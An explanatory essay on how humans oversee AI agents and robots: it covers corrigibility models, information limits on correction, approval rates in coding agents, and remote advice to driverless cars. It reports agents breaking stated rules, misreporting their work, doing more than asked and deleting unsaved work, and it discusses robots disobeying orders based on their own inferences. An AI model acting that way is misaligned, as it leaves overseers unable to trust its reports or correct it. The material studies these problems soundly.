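R is the reward by the person's own standards. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience. The more mistakes people make, the more the robot can eventually gain by correcting them, but it also takes longer to reach that gain because mistaken orders are worse evidence of what people want.

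The argument for disobedience assumes that the robot can represent what the person cares about. Suppose a robot rates three routes only by speed and smoothness:

| Route | Speed | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

The person orders the robot to take route B because the floor is wet on the other two. No weighting of speed and smoothness makes B better than both A and C. If the person likes speed and smoothness, C is best, and if they dislike both, A is. A robot that acts only on preferences it can represent will therefore never follow this order, no matter how often the person repeats it, while an obedient robot would take B and stay on the dry floor.

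Milli and colleagues respond to this problem by proposing robots that err on the side of obedience. Besides having a robot test for missing features, its designers can give it more features than it is likely to need. The robot can also act on whichever preferences make the person's orders most probable. In their model, a robot that does this follows a person's first order whenever any other robot that infers preferences would, and it acts the same way even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is.

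The test for missing features, in which the robot checks whether it can explain the person's first ten orders, works only if the missing feature affects those orders. If floors are wet on one day in a hundred and the robot gets one order a day, there is about a 90% chance that none of the ten will involve a wet floor. The robot would then pass the test and later ignore an important order given because the floor was wet.

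Complete obedience has its own risks. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. One compromise is to make obedience depend on the order. The case for disobeying is usually weakest for "stop", because obeying a mistaken "stop" often only causes a delay, while ignoring a justified one can do serious harm. An exception is when stopping is itself dangerous, as it can be on a motorway.

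All of these arguments assume that the robot is trying to serve the person. If it has other aims, it can ignore the overseer's suggestions just when the overseer needs to influence it.

### How fast an error can grow between suggestions

Even an agent that accepts every suggestion can get out of hand if its errors grow faster than the overseer can correct them. Control theory has an exact result for a simple case. Suppose a single number *x* measures the error, and it grows by a factor *a* at each step:

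*x*ₙ₊₁ = *a* *x*ₙ + *z*ₙ − *u*ₙ

Here *z* is a random disturbance and *u* is the correction, which depends only on the signals received so far. When *a* is greater than 1, the system is unstable, because an uncorrected error keeps growing. According to the data-rate theorem, no method can keep the error bounded with fewer than log₂ *a* bits per step on average.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, credit Nair and Evans with showing that log₂ *a* bits on average are also enough, under mild conditions on the disturbances. Kostina and colleagues showed that when the sender chooses from the same number of messages at every step, the smallest number that works is *a* rounded down, plus 1. Two messages are therefore enough for any error that less than doubles between signals.

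Suppose an overseer with a four-button panel can send one suggestion every 20 steps. Each suggestion carries at most 2 bits, which averages 0.1 bits per step, so the overseer can keep an error under control only if it grows by a factor of at most 2^0.1 ≈ 1.072 per step, or about 7%. Each press has four possible values, so it can narrow the range of possible errors to a quarter of its size at best, and the range keeps growing between presses. The table leaves out the random disturbances.

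| Growth per step | Growth over 20 steps | Range after the next press, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.65 times | 0.66 times |
| 7% | 3.87 times | 0.97 times |
| 10% | 6.73 times | 1.68 times |

At 10% growth, the range would be about 180 times as large after ten presses, even if the overseer never made a mistake.

If several errors grow independently, they have to share the channel. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general rule for linear systems, which is to add the logarithms of all growth factors above 1. If two errors grow at the same rate, the same panel could therefore contain growth of only about 3.5% per step in each.

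Mistaken presses lower the limit further. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* explains that a noisy channel's capacity must also be at least log₂ *a*. If the overseer presses a random button one time in five, the capacity is 1.15 bits per press, and the limit falls from 7% to about 4%. If any press could be a slip, very large errors also remain more likely than with a reliable channel.

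The theorem is only an analogy for AI agents, because a coding agent's mistakes can't be reduced to one number that grows at a constant rate. A wrong assumption may spread to every new file, or a failed test may expose it at once. The theorem also assumes that the sender can see the error and that both sides have agreed on how to encode messages. An agent that notices some of its own errors needs less information from the overseer. Still, the comparison suggests that an overseer has to make frequent as well as accurate corrections when mistakes build on one another.

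Some researchers draw stronger conclusions from similar theories. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases rules for designing AI agents on cybernetics, the science of control and communication. One principle of cybernetics is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that a controller's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it faces. *The CASE Framework* (2026) applies this law to human overseers and concludes that unaided oversight "fails mathematically", because the possible behaviors of AI agents multiply while human capacity stays the same.

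That conclusion is too strong, because many different mistakes have the same remedy. A developer who keeps old versions of a file can undo any of a thousand bad edits with one command. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) more usefully distinguishes what a controller can do from what it will do, and applies Ashby's law only to what it will do. By that standard, an overseer who has buttons for "approve" and "reject" but always presses "approve" has only one response.

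### Approving and rejecting a coding agent's actions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. At these rates, a yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.19 bits on average for a single action and 0.96 bits for a plan.

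A high approval rate could mean that most commands are harmless. To find out whether people notice dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and changed one approval request to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 86% approved it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

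Survey evidence also suggests that developers examine actions less closely than results. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't.

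A plan can show that the agent has misunderstood its goal. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command. Checking every action could catch these errors, but it leads people to stop reading.

Experienced users of Claude Code tend to watch the work instead of approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9% of turns. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

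### Why developers add words to a veto

A rejection by itself conveys little about what the agent should do. If 20 possible next actions are equally likely to be the right one, rejecting one leaves 19 and provides only 0.07 bits of information about which is right. Naming the right one would provide 4.3 bits. Coding agents therefore often let people explain a rejection. According to GitHub's instructions for Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, users can attach written feedback when they reject a request. They can also send new messages while the agent is working.

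Developers rely heavily on written objections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected in writing after another 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic had found that Claude Code asks more often than users interrupt, so this balance may depend on the users and their tasks.

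Tang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to classify 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to an agent's work (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026). The last column of the table relates their categories to the three faults.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Closest fault |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | None of the three, if the agent knew the rule and could have followed it |
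| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Wrong goal |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Any of the three, and it can hide them |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Missing skill, or a slip |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Misjudged situation |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Wrong goal |
| Ran malformed commands | 2.9% | Missing skill, or a slip |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several categories. Misdiagnosis, the fault that suggestions repair best, accounts for only about one episode in nine. In the largest category, the agent broke a rule that the developers had already stated in words, so instructions can fail there as well as suggestions. An overseer with a veto could still block such an action, but one who can only suggest depends on the agent to accept the suggestion. An overseer who believes a false report that a test succeeded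 has no reason to suggest anything.

Only 9.3% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues counted only problems to which a developer had objected, so these figures don't show how often agents notice and fix problems first. They found hard-to-reverse damage in just 11 episodes, including cases in which agents deleted unsaved work. A correction after such an action comes too late, whether the human suggests an action or writes a sentence.

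### Advice for driverless cars

Remote assistance for driverless cars comes close to oversight by suggestion alone. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff don't drive its cars or watch them continuously. A car sends them requests for specific information, and its software can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. The median one-way delay for messages between a car and an assistance centre was 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad.

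The questions are often multiple choice, according to a Waymo statement quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*. An answer to a question with four options carries at most 2 bits, like a press on the four-button panel. But the car chooses the question, which determines what the answer is about. If the question is whether the lane ahead is closed, for example, the car won't interpret "yes" as a change of destination.

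This arrangement helps only with problems the car detects. A car that misreads a scene with high confidence won't send a request for help, and an assistant who isn't watching can't volunteer a correction. Waymo also gives no figure for how often its cars reject the assistants' advice, so it is unclear how much influence the assistants have.

People also disagree about whether this is only advice. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that providing even one additional input can make someone a driver. In that view, a car that asks for help might briefly count as needing a human driver. The staff's responsibility would then depend on what their input does, whatever the company calls it.

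### Advice or permissions?

Waymo's software has the final say over the car's movements. Overseers might have more influence if they alone had permission to act. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these two arrangements in teams of AI agents. In each team, 4 to 16 agents each managed one researcher's computing jobs and shared a budget too small for all of them. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single agent that served all the researchers. With Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, the figures were 12% and 32%.

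Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead, an extra agent without jobs of its own. In one version, only the lead could start, change or stop jobs, and in the other it could only advise. Teams with either kind of lead beat the leaderless teams at every size. When the researchers also told the leads to rank jobs by value, both versions beat the single agent in teams of four and eight, but not in the largest teams. In this task, the agents mainly needed someone to set priorities, and a lead could do that without controlling their tools.

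The leads were AI agents that wrote messages, so the study doesn't show that a person could do the same with suggested actions. A person might also struggle to keep up with 16 agents.

In another task, giving a lead sole control didn't help. The agents placed group orders or made bookings for several people, one of whom had made a specific request. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the request. When only a lead could complete the order, the teams honoured the request in 47% of reruns, about the same as the 46% without any change. Agents often placed the order before they had read the message containing the request. When the software made them read all their messages first, they honoured the request in 73% of reruns.
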